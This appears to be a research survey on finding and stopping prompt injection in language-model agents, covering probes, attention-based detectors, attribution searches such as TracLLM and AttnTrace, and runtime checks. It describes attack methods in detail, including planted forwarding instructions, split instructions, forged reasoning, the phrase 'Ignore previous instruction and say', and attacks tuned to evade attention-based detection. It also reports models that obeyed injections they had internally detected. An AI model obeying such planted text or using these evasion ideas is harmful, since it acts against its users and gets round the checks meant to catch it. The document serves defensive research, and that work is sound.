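If *j* causes *i*, a small change in *j*'s past must sometimes change the predicted distribution of *i*. The causal links should therefore be visible in the gradients of a transformer that has learned this distribution. The proof assumes that no hidden cause creates false dependencies, that all effects take at least one time step, that the model's input goes back far enough and that no effects cancel exactly. It also assumes that each variable has its own independent noise, which the layers of a transformer lack.

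In simulations, the method matched or beat older ones across a wide range of conditions, but it found more false links as the number of hidden variables grew. Raw attention weights were a poor guide to the links in deep transformers, though they worked much better in single-layer models.

Hidden common causes matter less when the question is about the model itself. Suppose a model learns to forecast storms from barometer readings because nobody recorded the air pressure, which affects both the barometer and the weather. The model's gradients would be misleading about what causes storms, since moving the needle by hand does not cause one. But they could correctly show that the forecast depends on the barometer reading, and an investigator could confirm this by changing the reading and checking whether the forecast changes.

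Bai (2025) argues in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* that next-token prediction is a form of Granger inference, which limits what language models can learn about the effects of interventions. Even if this is right, researchers studying a model do not face the same limit, because they can intervene on it.

### Logs that nobody can rerun

Prediction-based methods could still help when an investigator has only a log, for example because the agent used a closed model that its developer has withdrawn, or because the mailbox has changed. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes methods that rebuild a graph of events from logs. One of them, AgentTrace, records the order of steps, the messages between agents and the data passed between steps. Like a wiring diagram, such a graph can show which messages could have influenced a step, but not whether they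 did.

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, offer a way to score those possible influences. Their measure, semantic transfer entropy, uses a language model to predict one speaker's recorded words with and without access to another speaker's earlier messages:

average of [ log *p*(reply | whole conversation) − log *p*(reply | conversation with the source hidden) ].

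This measure has the same form as a leave-one-out effect, but the scoring model did not write the reply. In 300 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity, the persuader's messages improved predictions of the other person's words by 1.70 bits per token. The other person's messages improved predictions of the persuader's words by only 0.05 bits per token.

A message can help predict a listener's reply without influencing the listener's decision. By this measure, replies depended less on the persuader's messages when the persuader told personal stories, but Goodall and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the stories were less persuasive. The method also hides the source only from the reply being scored, so other messages can still pass on what the source wrote.

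To apply this to the email assistant, an investigator could give the log to an open model and score the recorded forwarding call with and without message three. The result would be most convincing for the address. If the address appears only in message three and nobody could have guessed it, the assistant almost certainly got it from there. The decision to forward is harder to trace. A scoring model that readily follows planted instructions might assign the decision a much higher probability with message three visible, even if the original assistant had another reason. The developer may also have left the system prompt or the assistant's reasoning out of the log, and either could be a hidden driver of the decision.

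Goodall and colleagues also have a method for separating the redundancy of two sources from their synergy. Redundancy is the smaller of the gains from each source alone, and synergy is the gain that requires both. With two copies of the instruction, the earlier figures give a redundancy of 3.78 and a synergy of only 0.02. With an instruction split into two necessary halves, redundancy is zero and synergy is 3.81. An investigator could calculate these quantities for a log, although they would describe the scoring model's predictions.

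No published study appears to directly compare Granger causality or transfer entropy with context removal on prompt injection. Recent work on the causes of injected behavior, such as *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), uses interventions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept a method that doesn't rerun each incident if researchers had first validated it with interventions on representative cases and reported its error rates. To validate log scoring this way, researchers could attack open agents, score the logs with a different model, and then rerun the agents with each message removed in turn to see how often the scores identified the message that caused the behavior.

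## What changes inside a model that obeys an injected instruction?

An email assistant that obeys the instruction in message three must have different internal states from one that ignores it, unless random token sampling caused the change in behavior. Researchers have looked for these differences in attention and the residual stream. Most of their methods detect whether the context contains a planted instruction, which is easier than explaining why a model follows it.

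### Attention that leaves the user's task

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) studied attention at the last token of the prompt, the position from which a model produces the first word of its response. When the data in the prompt contained an injected instruction, some attention heads at that position shifted their attention from the user's instruction to the injected one. The shift was larger for attack styles that succeeded more often.

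To find these heads, Hung and colleagues told a model to say a random word and followed this with one of 30 unrelated sentences. In the attacked version, they added "Ignore previous instruction and say" and another word. They kept a head if its attention to the original instruction satisfied

*μ*(clean) − 4*σ*(clean) > *μ*(attacked) + 4*σ*(attacked),

where *μ* is the mean and *σ* the standard deviation. Suppose a head's attention to the instruction averages 0.60 on clean prompts and 0.20 on attacked ones. With a standard deviation of 0.04 in both cases, the head passes, because 0.44 is greater than 0.36. With a standard deviation of 0.06, it fails. Only about 0.3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B passed, or roughly three out of 1,024.

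The detector averages the attention these heads give to the user's instruction and flags a prompt if this average, called the focus score, is too low. Hung and colleagues measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a random attacked prompt has a lower focus score than a random clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On two sets of short attacks, the detector's AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 for five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Averaging all the heads in Llama-3-8B instead of the selected ones lowered the AUROC on one set from 0.99 to 0.82. The researchers did not alter the attention weights, so their results don't show that the shift in attention makes a model obey the injected instruction.

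### Injections that leave attention on the task

A planted instruction doesn't have to conflict with the user's. An attacker could write in message three that the assistant must send the contract to an archive before it can write the summary, and the assistant might then attend to the user's request throughout.

Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office and banking tasks and encounter planted instructions in tool results. The average AUROC for the same five models was only 0.57, and selecting the heads with AgentDojo examples raised it to 0.62. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of heads gave the user's instruction a larger share of their attention during attacks, and Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all such heads.

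Their own extension of the detector learned a weight for each head, so it could use shifts in either direction. It reached 0.94 after training on AgentDojo. Attention therefore contained evidence of the attacks, but often not the shift that Hung and colleagues had described. The AgentDojo set was small, though, and Attention Tracker did better on two other sets of attacks on agents, averaging 0.72 and 0.89.

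Detectors can also react to instructions that help with the user's task. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a grammar tool that returns "use active voice for clarity" to a writing assistant. They trained a classifier on the attention between a tool's response and the user's request, with separate classes for conflicting instructions, helpful instructions and text without instructions. It detected conflicting instructions better than a classifier that grouped helpful instructions with text without instructions. Jia and colleagues attribute the improvement to the similar attention patterns that helpful and conflicting instructions can produce.

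### States before and after outside text

TaskTracker, the method in Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), *Get my drift?*, compares a model's residual stream before and after it reads outside text. It records the state at the last token twice and takes the difference:

*δ* = *h*(user's request and outside text) − *h*(user's request).

A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in a state, then predicts from *δ* whether the outside text contains an injected task. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained their probes on encyclopedia paragraphs with harmless extra tasks, such as trivia questions. On a test set with attacks that were not in the training data, the probe at the best layer reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 in each of six models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters.

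The choice of layer mattered most when the clean text also contained questions. In one test, the poisoned paragraphs told the model to answer a question, while the clean ones only mentioned the same question ("you may be wondering: what's the capital of France?"). In a small Phi-3 model, the AUROC for telling the two apart was 0.58 at layer 7 and 0.99 at layer 15. The later layers apparently distinguish an instruction from a question that the text merely mentions.

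The researchers also trained a network to compute a distance between the two states. When they fed in the outside text a word at a time, the distance began to rise where the injected task started, which could help locate it. But the distance was about the same whether or not the model carried out the task. A run in which the assistant ignored message three could therefore produce much the same distance as one in which it forwarded the contract.

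*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same separation in newer agents. The researchers used linear probes to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection, based on the model's hidden state just before it began to respond. They tested eight open models, ranging from 2 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3). The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 on attacks, tasks and system prompts that were all new to them. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose each model's best layer using the same test data.

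Dong and colleagues then had a language model rewrite planted text until it succeeded against Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B. The existing probes still detected the injections, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992. An injection can therefore be almost perfectly detectable from a model's state while the model obeys it, which they call a knowledge–action gap. They also read the models' reasoning on turns where a probe had detected an injection and found two common failures. Either the reasoning didn't address the risk, or it identified the risk and the model acted anyway.

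### Confusion about who is speaking

Chat software puts tags around each piece of text to mark its role, such as user message, tool output or model reasoning. Developers train models to follow the user and to treat tool output as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that injections succeed because a model's internal representation of role depends more on how text is written than on its tags.

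The researchers tested this by training probes to identify role tags from the model's state at each token. They wrapped the same passages of web text in the tags for each of five roles, so the probes could not learn to tell the roles apart by style. They then applied a probe to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b. With correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% when the researchers removed all the tags and 85% when they tagged the whole conversation as the user's words. In four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the probes still gave text written by users but tagged as tool output a 76% to 88% probability of being the user's.

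The probe's output also predicted obedience. Ye and colleagues hid a command to upload a secret file in web pages that an agent had to summarize. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it, which sometimes claimed that the command came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe assigned the lowest probabilities that the command came from the user, and 70% of the time when it assigned the highest. The correlation held after the researchers controlled for the role that the surrounding text claimed.

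In another experiment, researchers added forged reasoning to harmful requests. The forgeries imitated the target model's own reasoning style and concluded that it should comply. These attacks succeeded 61% of the time. When the researchers reworded the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the style, success fell to 10%, and the forged text's average probability of being reasoning fell from 79% to 29%. Absurd justifications, such as the color of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones.

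The attack's style clearly affected obedience in this experiment, but it is less certain whether the internal representation did. Rewording an attack could separately change the probe's output and the model's behavior, just as the unrecorded neuron D drove both X and Z. To test whether the representation matters, we would have to change it while keeping the text the same.

### From reading a state to editing it

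Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, a study from October 2026, both read and edited such states. For the reading test, they placed the same command in two kinds of user message:

- "Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76."
- "Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76."

The command is an instruction in the first message and data in the second. Some versions put it in quotation marks. In the strictest test, the researchers reversed how quotation marks matched up with instructions and data after training, so a probe that had learned to rely on the marks would fail. The probe's AUROC was still 0.924 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 for Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that used only features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.508. But both kinds of message come from the user, so this test concerns what the user wants done with the command, whereas Ye and colleagues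 tested who seems to be speaking.

Yu and colleagues then defined a role direction *d*, the difference between the average state for instructions and the average state for data, scaled to a length of 1. They used it in activation patching with 100 pairs of new requests to Qwen-2.5-7B. One request in each pair needed a weather tool and the other a calculator. If *h* is the calculator run's state at the last token and *h*′ is the weather run's, the two patches were

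role patch: *h* + *dd*ᵀ(*h*′ − *h*),
orthogonal patch: *h* + (*I* − *dd*ᵀ)(*h*′ − *h*).

The role patch replaces a single number, the state's coordinate along *d*, while the orthogonal patch replaces the rest of the state. The table shows how often each patch switched the model's choice from the calculator to the weather tool.

| Layer | Whole state | Role patch | Orthogonal patch |
|---|---|---|---|
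| 8, 12 and 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

In a separate, less strict test on the same model, a probe separated instructions from data perfectly at layer 4. The probe could therefore detect the distinction well before the layers where editing along the role direction had much effect on the model's choice of tool.

Both requests were real instructions and so had the same role, yet replacing the role coordinate nearly always changed which tool the model called. By layer 18, the role direction probably also carries information about the coming action. Yu and colleagues say that the test measures how sensitive the model is to changes along this direction, not the effect of role alone. The test is therefore weak evidence that confusion about roles makes models obey.

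### Edits during attacks

The researchers next swapped states between pairs of AgentDojo runs in Qwen-2.5-7B. The two runs in each pair had the same user task and the same format of tool output, but the agent obeyed the attacker in only one of them. At layer 20, putting the obeying run's last-token state into the resisting run raised the attack success rate to 65.4%. The reverse swap lowered the rate in the obeying runs to 15.2%. Control edits to the resisting runs, including a patch at a different position, gave rates of only 5.6% to 7.5%. Like other patches of a late state at the last token, these swaps don't show what led to the decision to obey.

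To edit a run without a second one, Yu and colleagues used

*h* ← *h* − *λ* max(0, *h*·*d* − *m*) *d*,

where *m* is the average coordinate along *d* in harmless runs. The edit does nothing unless the coordinate is above that average. For AgentDojo, they took *d* from the difference between obeying and resisting runs in a separate training set. They then applied the edit at different positions in 96 runs per model, at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 22 in Llama.

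| Position of the edit | Qwen: probe AUROC | Qwen: attack success | Llama: probe AUROC | Llama: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 84.4% | – | 83.3% |
| Last token before the action | 0.972 | 31.3% | 0.955 | 33.3% |
| Injected text | 0.842 | 28.1% | 0.835 | 30.2% |
| Random earlier token | 0.504 | 83.3% | 0.502 | 82.3% |

The probe worked best at the last token, but editing the injected text reduced attacks at least as much as editing the last token. The two edits differed by only three runs per model.

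A single edit worked less well in longer runs. From Qwen's third step onward, 84.1% of attacks succeeded after an edit at layer 24, compared with 38.6% after one at layer 20. The researchers saw more attention to the tool output between those layers, which suggests the model was processing it again, but they did not identify the components responsible. Editing the whole tool output at layer 24 worked much better than editing one token.

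The edits also transferred poorly between kinds of outside text. The next table gives attack success rates for Qwen on two parts of AgentDojo, one with Slack messages and one with office tools such as email.

| | Slack attacks | Office attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 34.6% | 31.2% |
| Direction learned from Slack | 21.8% | 30.5% |
| Direction learned from office tools | 32.2% | 20.2% |

The original role direction barely changed the success rate on Slack, leaving it at 33.8%. But a role probe could still distinguish instructions from data across sources. Its AUROC fell only from 0.972 to 0.958 after the researchers removed the part of the state that identified the text's source.

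Most of the attacks did not adapt to the edits. When attackers adapted, an edit that had worked on ordinary attacks failed to protect Llama, and the attacks' success rate went from 26.3% to 27.4%. Yu and colleagues also edited only open models with at most 9 billion parameters. Dong and colleagues showed that injections are readable in much larger models, but that doesn't show where an edit would change those models' actions.

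### Why a readable state may not control the action

Suppose the assistant's state contains two numbers, *a* and *b*, which are both 1 when message three contains the planted instruction and 0 when it doesn't. Later layers compute the logit for forwarding minus the logit for summarizing as 6*b* − 2. A probe can detect the instruction perfectly from *a*, but setting *a* to zero leaves the difference at 4, so the assistant still forwards. Setting *b* to zero lowers the difference to −2, and the assistant summarizes.

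A probe that detects the instruction therefore shows that information about it reached that state, but not that the state contributed to the forwarding. A failed edit also doesn't prove that the instruction had no effect, because the edit may have missed *b*.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a more general account. Let *P* be the total probability of the tokens that express a concept, such as the names of forwarding tools. For a small edit *v*, they show that

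change in *P* ≈ *σ*(*Jv*) × *σ*(*r*) × corr(*r*, *Jv*).

*Jv* is the list of changes that the edit makes to the logits, and *r* is 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others. The standard deviations *σ* and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The three factors are:

- **Capacity**, *σ*(*Jv*), measures how strongly the edit affects the output at all. In the example, an edit to *a* has a capacity of zero.
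- **Responsiveness**, *σ*(*r*), equals √(*P*(1 − *P*)). It is 0.5 when *P* is 50% but only about 0.1 when *P* is 1%, so a small edit has less effect on an action the model is very unlikely to take.
- **Alignment**, corr(*r*, *Jv*), measures whether the edit favors the right tokens. If it is negative, the edit makes the concept less likely.

Shafran and Geva found that the output of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters was sensitive to only about 1% of the possible directions in the residual stream, and that these directions changed with the context. They studied concepts such as trust and geographic locations, not injections, but their finding may help explain why an edit learned from Slack messages fails on email.

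Ordinary linear probes often pick directions with little effect on the output, because they are trained only to detect the concept. In the same study, restricting the probes to directions the output is sensitive to made edits 17% to 118% more effective, depending on the model, and reduced detection accuracy by only 3%.

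## How is planted text found in a very long context?

A probe can show that a model has read a planted instruction, but an investigator still has to find it. Testing each of five emails is easy, but a 20,000-word context divided into 100-word spans has 200 candidates to test.

More candidates also mean more false matches. If each harmless span had an independent 1% chance of outscoring the planted one, the planted span would not rank first 18% of the time among 20 harmless spans and 87% of the time among 200.

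The scores also become less reliable. Attention spreads over more text, and when several spans support the same output, each gets less of it. Removing text can also change an output's probability just by shortening the context, regardless of what was removed. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) suspect that this noise is one reason removal-based methods perform poorly in long contexts.

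### A password in irrelevant text

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, measured how length affects methods that score individual tokens. They hid a made-up fact in unrelated text, such as the password to a fictional zone, and asked the model for it at the end. When the model answered correctly, they applied each method to the answer and calculated

hit ratio = score of the system prompt, secret sentence and question ÷ score of all tokens.

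The table gives hit ratios for Mistral-7B. AT2 is the method that learns which attention heads to rely on, and ABO is the researchers' own method.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.2% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Gradient times input | 13.6% | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| Estimated Shapley values | 15.5% | 10.3% | 3.7% |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 14.4% | 5.6% |
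| ABO | 45.3% | 27.8% | 15.4% |

At 10,000 tokens, all six existing methods tested gave more than 94% of the total score to irrelevant text. Much of the misplaced score went to punctuation and common words such as "the".

These figures understate how well the methods rank tokens. The share of the score that goes to irrelevant tokens grows partly because there are more of them. AT2 gave the average relevant token about 3 times the score of the average irrelevant one in a 1,000-token context, and about 8 times in a 10,000-token context. An investigator who looks only at the highest-scoring passage might therefore still find the planted text. Some of the score on punctuation may also be correct, because punctuation after the secret sentence can carry information copied from it.

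ABO, short for attention bias optimization, grew out of an experiment with three contradictory passwords. The model usually gave the first one. When Zhang and colleagues added a growing constant to the raw attention scores of the second, its probability rose from about 14% to 40% and the model's answer changed. ABO gives every input token *i* an adjustable constant *α*ᵢ of this kind, shared by all heads and layers, and chooses the constants that minimize

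−log P(output | context, *α*) + *λ* Σᵢ *σ*(*α*ᵢ).

The first term rewards constants that make the output more likely. The second is a penalty that discourages raising attention to tokens that don't help. In the penalty, *σ* is an S-shaped function and *λ* sets the penalty's strength. The constants then serve as the tokens' scores.

In a separate test, the researchers deleted the 95% of tokens with the lowest scores and asked Qwen3-14B questions about the remaining text. It answered 51.2% correctly with ABO's scores and 36.2% with AT2's. But ABO needs a new optimization for each output, and its results vary between runs. ABO also measures what would happen if the model gave more attention to a token, which may differ from what the model relied on. If the email assistant obeyed message three and gave little attention to the copy in message five, extra attention to message five might make forwarding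 just as likely.

### Searching by halves

An investigator usually needs a few spans, not a score for every token. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, search for them by testing large pieces first, as AttriBoT does. To find five spans among 160, TracLLM works as follows:

1. Halve the context repeatedly until there are more than five groups, which gives eight groups of 20 spans.
2. Score each group by its contribution to the output.
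3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores.
4. Halve each of these, score the ten new groups and again keep five.
5. Repeat until every remaining group is a single span.

No round has more than ten groups, so the number of model runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of spans.

AttriBoT's search can discard both copies of a repeated instruction because it relies on leave-one-out effects, and removing one copy may change little while the other remains. TracLLM reduces this risk by running the search with three kinds of score: the score of each group alone, its leave-one-out score, and a Shapley estimate from 20 random orders. It then doubles each span's leave-one-out score and takes the highest of the three as the span's final score.

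The Shapley estimate averages only the largest 20% of a group's contributions. This makes the planted spans stand out more, but the scores no longer add up to the total effect. In the earlier example with two copies of the instruction, a copy raises the probability of forwarding by 0.86 if it is added first and 0.02 if it is added second, so it scores 0.86 instead of the ordinary average of 0.44. When the assistant needs both halves of an instruction, each half raises the probability by 0 if it is added first and 0.88 if it is added second, so it scores 0.88 instead of 0.44.

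Wang and colleagues proved that with exact Shapley values, the search finds every responsible span if any one of them is enough to cause the output or if all of them are needed. The proof assumes that the search keeps at least as many groups as there are responsible spans, and that no other text affects whether the model produces the output. It doesn't cover an attack with three fragments of which any two are enough. If two of those fragments land in the same group, adding the third never changes the result, so the search may discard the third.

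The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B. In one set, the researchers inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer at five random places in documents that averaged 10,600 to 18,400 words. In another, they planted five false passages per question in a database, and the model answered from the 50 passages the software retrieved. Each method returned five spans. Precision is the share of those five that contained planted text, and recall is the share of all spans containing planted text that were among the five. The table shows precision and time per output on one dataset from each set.

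| Method | Instructions (MuSiQue) | Time | Falsehoods (HotpotQA) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 s | 0.27 | 27 s |
| Shapley value, 5 or 10 orders | 0.68 | 456 s | 0.75 | 146 s |
| ContextCite, 500 masks | 0.72 | 411 s | 0.74 | 170 s |
| Each span alone | 0.94 | 4 s | 0.77 | 2 s |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 s | 0.80 | 135 s |

Leave-one-out did badly because when one copy of the planted text was removed, the remaining copies could still cause the same output. TracLLM's recall on MuSiQue was 0.77, which is close to the maximum possible. Recall could not reach 1 because some insertions straddled two spans, so about six spans contained planted text and each method could return only five.

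Scoring each span alone was as precise as TracLLM on the planted instructions and took about a hundredth of the time. But it does poorly when the model's output depends on two texts together. In one test, one planted text was an instruction to ignore the question and output Bob's favorite phrase, and another gave that phrase as "No idea". Scoring each span alone found 14% of the planted spans, while TracLLM found 95%. TracLLM also did better when there was only one copy of an instruction, with an average recall of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for scoring each span alone.

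A Shapley estimate from 20 orders was about as accurate as TracLLM but much slower. For the longest documents, it took 71 minutes per output, compared with 11 for TracLLM.

The researchers also tested removing the five spans TracLLM identified. With three copies of the instruction in each MuSiQue document, this cut the attack success rate from 77% to 3%. For attacks with ten copies, they removed five spans at a time and repeated the search until the output changed, which took about two searches on average. In their own test with hidden sentences, TracLLM found 96% of the spans containing them, so ranking can be accurate even in a long context.

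### Attention on random subsets

AttnTrace takes seconds instead of minutes because it uses attention weights. It first averages the attention from the output to each token across all heads and layers. It then scores a span by averaging only the five highest token values in it.

Averaging attention weights over a whole span can hide a few important tokens. Suppose five tokens in a 100-token planted passage each have an attention weight of 100, in arbitrary units, and the other 95 have a weight of 1. Their average is about 6, which is less than that of an ordinary passage where every token has a weight of 7. Averaging only the top five tokens in each passage gives 100 for the planted passage and 7 for the ordinary one. In practice, the heavily weighted tokens are often periods.

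Competition between planted spans is a separate problem. For one attention head, let *m* be the number of tokens that could each lead to the output, and let Δ be the largest gap between the highest of their raw attention scores and any other. Wang and colleagues show that

largest attention weight ≤ 1 / (1 + (*m* − 1)*e*^(−Δ)).

If all the raw scores are equal, Δ is zero and no token can receive more than 1/*m* of the head's attention. When the researchers replaced more of the ordinary passages with false ones, the largest weight on any planted token fell, which is consistent with the formula.

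AttnTrace draws a random 40% of the spans, scores them, and repeats this 30 times. A span's final score is the sum of its scores in the subsets that contain it, divided by 30.

For example, suppose one head divides its attention equally among the copies of a planted instruction, while another always gives 0.25 of its attention to an ordinary passage and the rest to the first token of the prompt. With five copies in the context, each copy receives 0.20, so the ordinary passage ranks above all of them. A random 40% of the spans contains two copies on average. With two copies, each receives 0.50 and ranks above the ordinary passage, which still receives 0.25. The order changes in this example only because the ranking combines heads. Within a single head, if the raw scores stay the same, removing spans raises all the remaining weights by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged.

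On falsehoods planted in HotpotQA, AttnTrace had a precision and recall of 0.95 and took about 8 seconds per output, while TracLLM had 0.80 and took 135 seconds. AT2 reached only 0.66, possibly because the attention heads it learned to weight most heavily matter less for this task. On instructions planted in MuSiQue, AttnTrace had a precision of 0.99 and took 22 seconds.

The researchers tested 15 attacks in all, each with three planted texts. The attacks on memory targeted an agent that handles health records. AttnTrace again selected five spans, which the researchers then removed.

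| Attacks | Recall | Attack success before removal | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six kinds of planted instruction | 89–94% | 57–86% | 1–3% |
| Four attacks through retrieved passages | 96–100% | 32–56% | 0–6% |
| Five attacks through an agent's memory | 94–100% | 76–93% | 2–7% |

Some of the remaining successes may not be caused by planted text. For two of the attacks through retrieved passages, the model gave the attacker's answer 4% to 6% of the time even without an attack.

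AttnTrace is not the best choice for every attack. RAGOrigin, which scores each retrieved text separately, reached a precision of 0.97 on HotpotQA in half the time AttnTrace took. But when the researchers split an instruction into four pieces and scattered them through MuSiQue documents, RAGOrigin's precision fell to 0.33, while AttnTrace's was 0.78. They left the user's request out of this test because the model otherwise tended to resist the attack.

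An attacker who knows about AttnTrace could try to write text that controls the output without drawing much of the model's attention. In one test, an optimization program searched for such text, and its attacks succeeded 94% to 98% of the time. AttnTrace still ranked the planted text first in every successful attack. The test covered only 50 questions with ten ordinary passages each, so it provides little evidence about such attacks in long contexts.

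### Tracing a closed model through an open one

Outsiders can't read the attention weights of a closed model, but they can give its context and output to an open model. AttnTrace measures which spans of the context the open model attends to while processing the closed model's output. The open model doesn't have to follow the planted instruction itself.

Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to trace outputs from closed models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On MuSiQue, recall ranged from 0.87 to 0.92. For GPT-5, the newest of these models, removing the five identified spans reduced the attack success rate from 60% to zero. This drop is stronger evidence than the attention scores because it shows a change in GPT-5's own behavior.

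Wang and colleagues also applied AttnTrace to scientific papers. The newspaper Nikkei had found that researchers at 14 universities hid instructions in papers, for example in white or tiny text, to get favorable reviews from language models. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to review one such paper of 18,350 words, and it strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace, using Llama-3.1-8B, took 36 seconds to analyze the paper and ranked the span with the hidden instruction first. The case study doesn't include a review of the paper without the instruction, so it doesn't show whether the instruction caused the recommendation.

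TracLLM has also traced an output from a closed system, Google's AI search summaries, which once advised a user to mix glue into pizza sauce. Using Llama-3.1-8B as the open model, TracLLM identified the joke responsible for this advice among 303 Reddit comments.

These cases may be unusually easy because the planted text closely resembles the output. Most of the planted instructions in the tests contained the wrong answer word for word. Wang and colleagues found that ranking spans by their similarity in meaning to the output gave a precision of 0.72 on MuSiQue, the same as ContextCite. An open model could find such text even if the closed model processes it differently.

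The four-part attack is a harder test because only two of its parts contain the attacker's instruction, half in each. The other two are directions to find the halves and join them. AttnTrace found 77% to 87% of the planted spans that led to GPT-4o-mini's outputs, and similar wording alone probably can't explain that many.

TracLLM can test a closed model directly if an investigator can still query it. When the model's probabilities aren't available, TracLLM removes text, collects new outputs and measures how many words and phrases they share with the original output. This method had a recall of 0.90 for GPT-4o-mini.

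### Locating a cause and detecting an attack

TracLLM and AttnTrace start from an output that somebody already knows is bad. They always return the requested number of spans, even if the context contains no attack. If the email assistant forwarded a contract by mistake, AttnTrace would still list five spans, and the top one might be an ordinary message about contracts. The investigator can check whether the listed spans caused the mistake by removing them and running the assistant again. If it still forwards the contract, something else was probably enough to cause the mistake.

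Long contexts also make it difficult to detect whether there is an attack at all. PromptLocate uses a detector to locate planted instructions without starting from a bad output. When Wang and colleagues tried it on MuSiQue, about 1,093 of the 1,173 tokens it marked were harmless. They suspect that the underlying detector had not learned to handle long contexts. PromptLocate also can't find planted falsehoods, because it looks only for instructions.

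Tracing can help a detector by first selecting a few influential spans for it to examine. On long MuSiQue documents, the detector DataSentinel classified every clean context as an attack. When it examined only AttnTrace's top three spans, it wrongly flagged 6% of clean contexts but missed up to 21% of successful attacks, depending on the attack type. For Attention Tracker, which looks for shifts in the model's attention away from the user's task, the same change raised the AUROC on a basic attack from 0.70 to 0.95.

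A false alarm rate of 6% may still be too high for routine monitoring. If one run in 1,000 contained an attack, the detector would flag about 60 clean runs for every attacked run. An investigator who starts from a known bad output avoids most of this problem.

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) also traces before it detects. It moves a ten-token window through the context to find the places that receive the most attention from the agent's latest action. It keeps the top three, each with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after. The extra text makes it less likely that a fixed span will cut an instruction in two.

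A small language model, the monitor, then reads these excerpts together with the user's task and the agent's action. It applies written rules, such as treating text that requests work beyond the user's task as an injection. It gives a brief explanation and copies out any planted instruction it finds. The researchers trained the monitor on 20,000 examples, half of which contained injections.

The AgentWatcher paper compares its detector with five existing ones on simulated office tasks (AgentDojo), web tasks (WASP) and long documents. The table shows attack success rates, using summaries of government reports as the long-document example. The last column gives the quality of those summaries without an attack, on a scale from 0 to 1.

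| Defense | AgentDojo | WASP | Government reports | Summary quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 31% | 86% | 0.31 |
| PromptArmor | 14% | 8% | 85% | 0.31 |
| PromptGuard | 13% | 26% | 86% | 0.31 |
| DataSentinel | 14% | 10% | 12% | 0.07 |
| PIGuard | 6% | 13% | 80% | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7% | 4% | 23% | 0.31 |
| AgentWatcher | 1% | 2% | 6% | 0.31 |
| AgentWatcher's monitor without tracing | 1% | Not tested | 6% | 0.31 |

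AgentWatcher had the lowest attack success rate in all three tests. Without an attack, it completed 71% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 73% when no defense was used. But tracing contributed little to these results. On AgentDojo and government reports, the monitor did just as well without tracing, when it read the whole context. The largest difference was on a code completion dataset, where tracing reduced one attack's success rate from 10% to 3%. Most of AgentWatcher's advantage over the other detectors therefore seems to come from its monitor and rules.

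An alarm from AgentWatcher also doesn't show that the flagged text caused the action. The monitor's instructions require it to report an injection even if the agent ignored it. In one false alarm, the user wanted to buy a pencil set, and the monitor flagged an ordinary email asking for a replacement light bulb.

The rules can also miss planted instructions. For agents that use tools, one rule exempts any instruction from a source named in the user's task, such as an email from Alice that the user wants the agent to read. This lets the agent follow legitimate requests, but it could also protect an attacker's instructions. If the user asks the assistant to summarize message three, a literal reading of the rule would exempt that message's instruction to forward the contract.

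## Can tracing stop an agent before it acts on planted text?

The software around an agent can hold back a tool call until it passes a check. Some defenses use that pause to run a small causal experiment. When the email assistant proposes to forward a contract, the experiment estimates whether the proposal came from the user's request or from the messages the assistant has read. Searching a mailbox does little harm, so a defense can run this test only before consequential actions such as sending mail, moving money or deleting files.

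One way to run the experiment is to remove the user's request and see whether the assistant still makes the call. If it does, the outside content was sufficient to produce the call. Another is to remove or weaken the outside content and see whether the call disappears, which tests whether that content was necessary.

### Rerunning the agent without the user's request

An early version, *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), runs the agent a second time at each step without the user's request. The second run uses only the tool results and a neutral prompt, which asks for a summary and tells the agent to carry out any instructions it finds. If the original run proposes a call similar to one from the second run, MELON stops the agent before the call takes effect.

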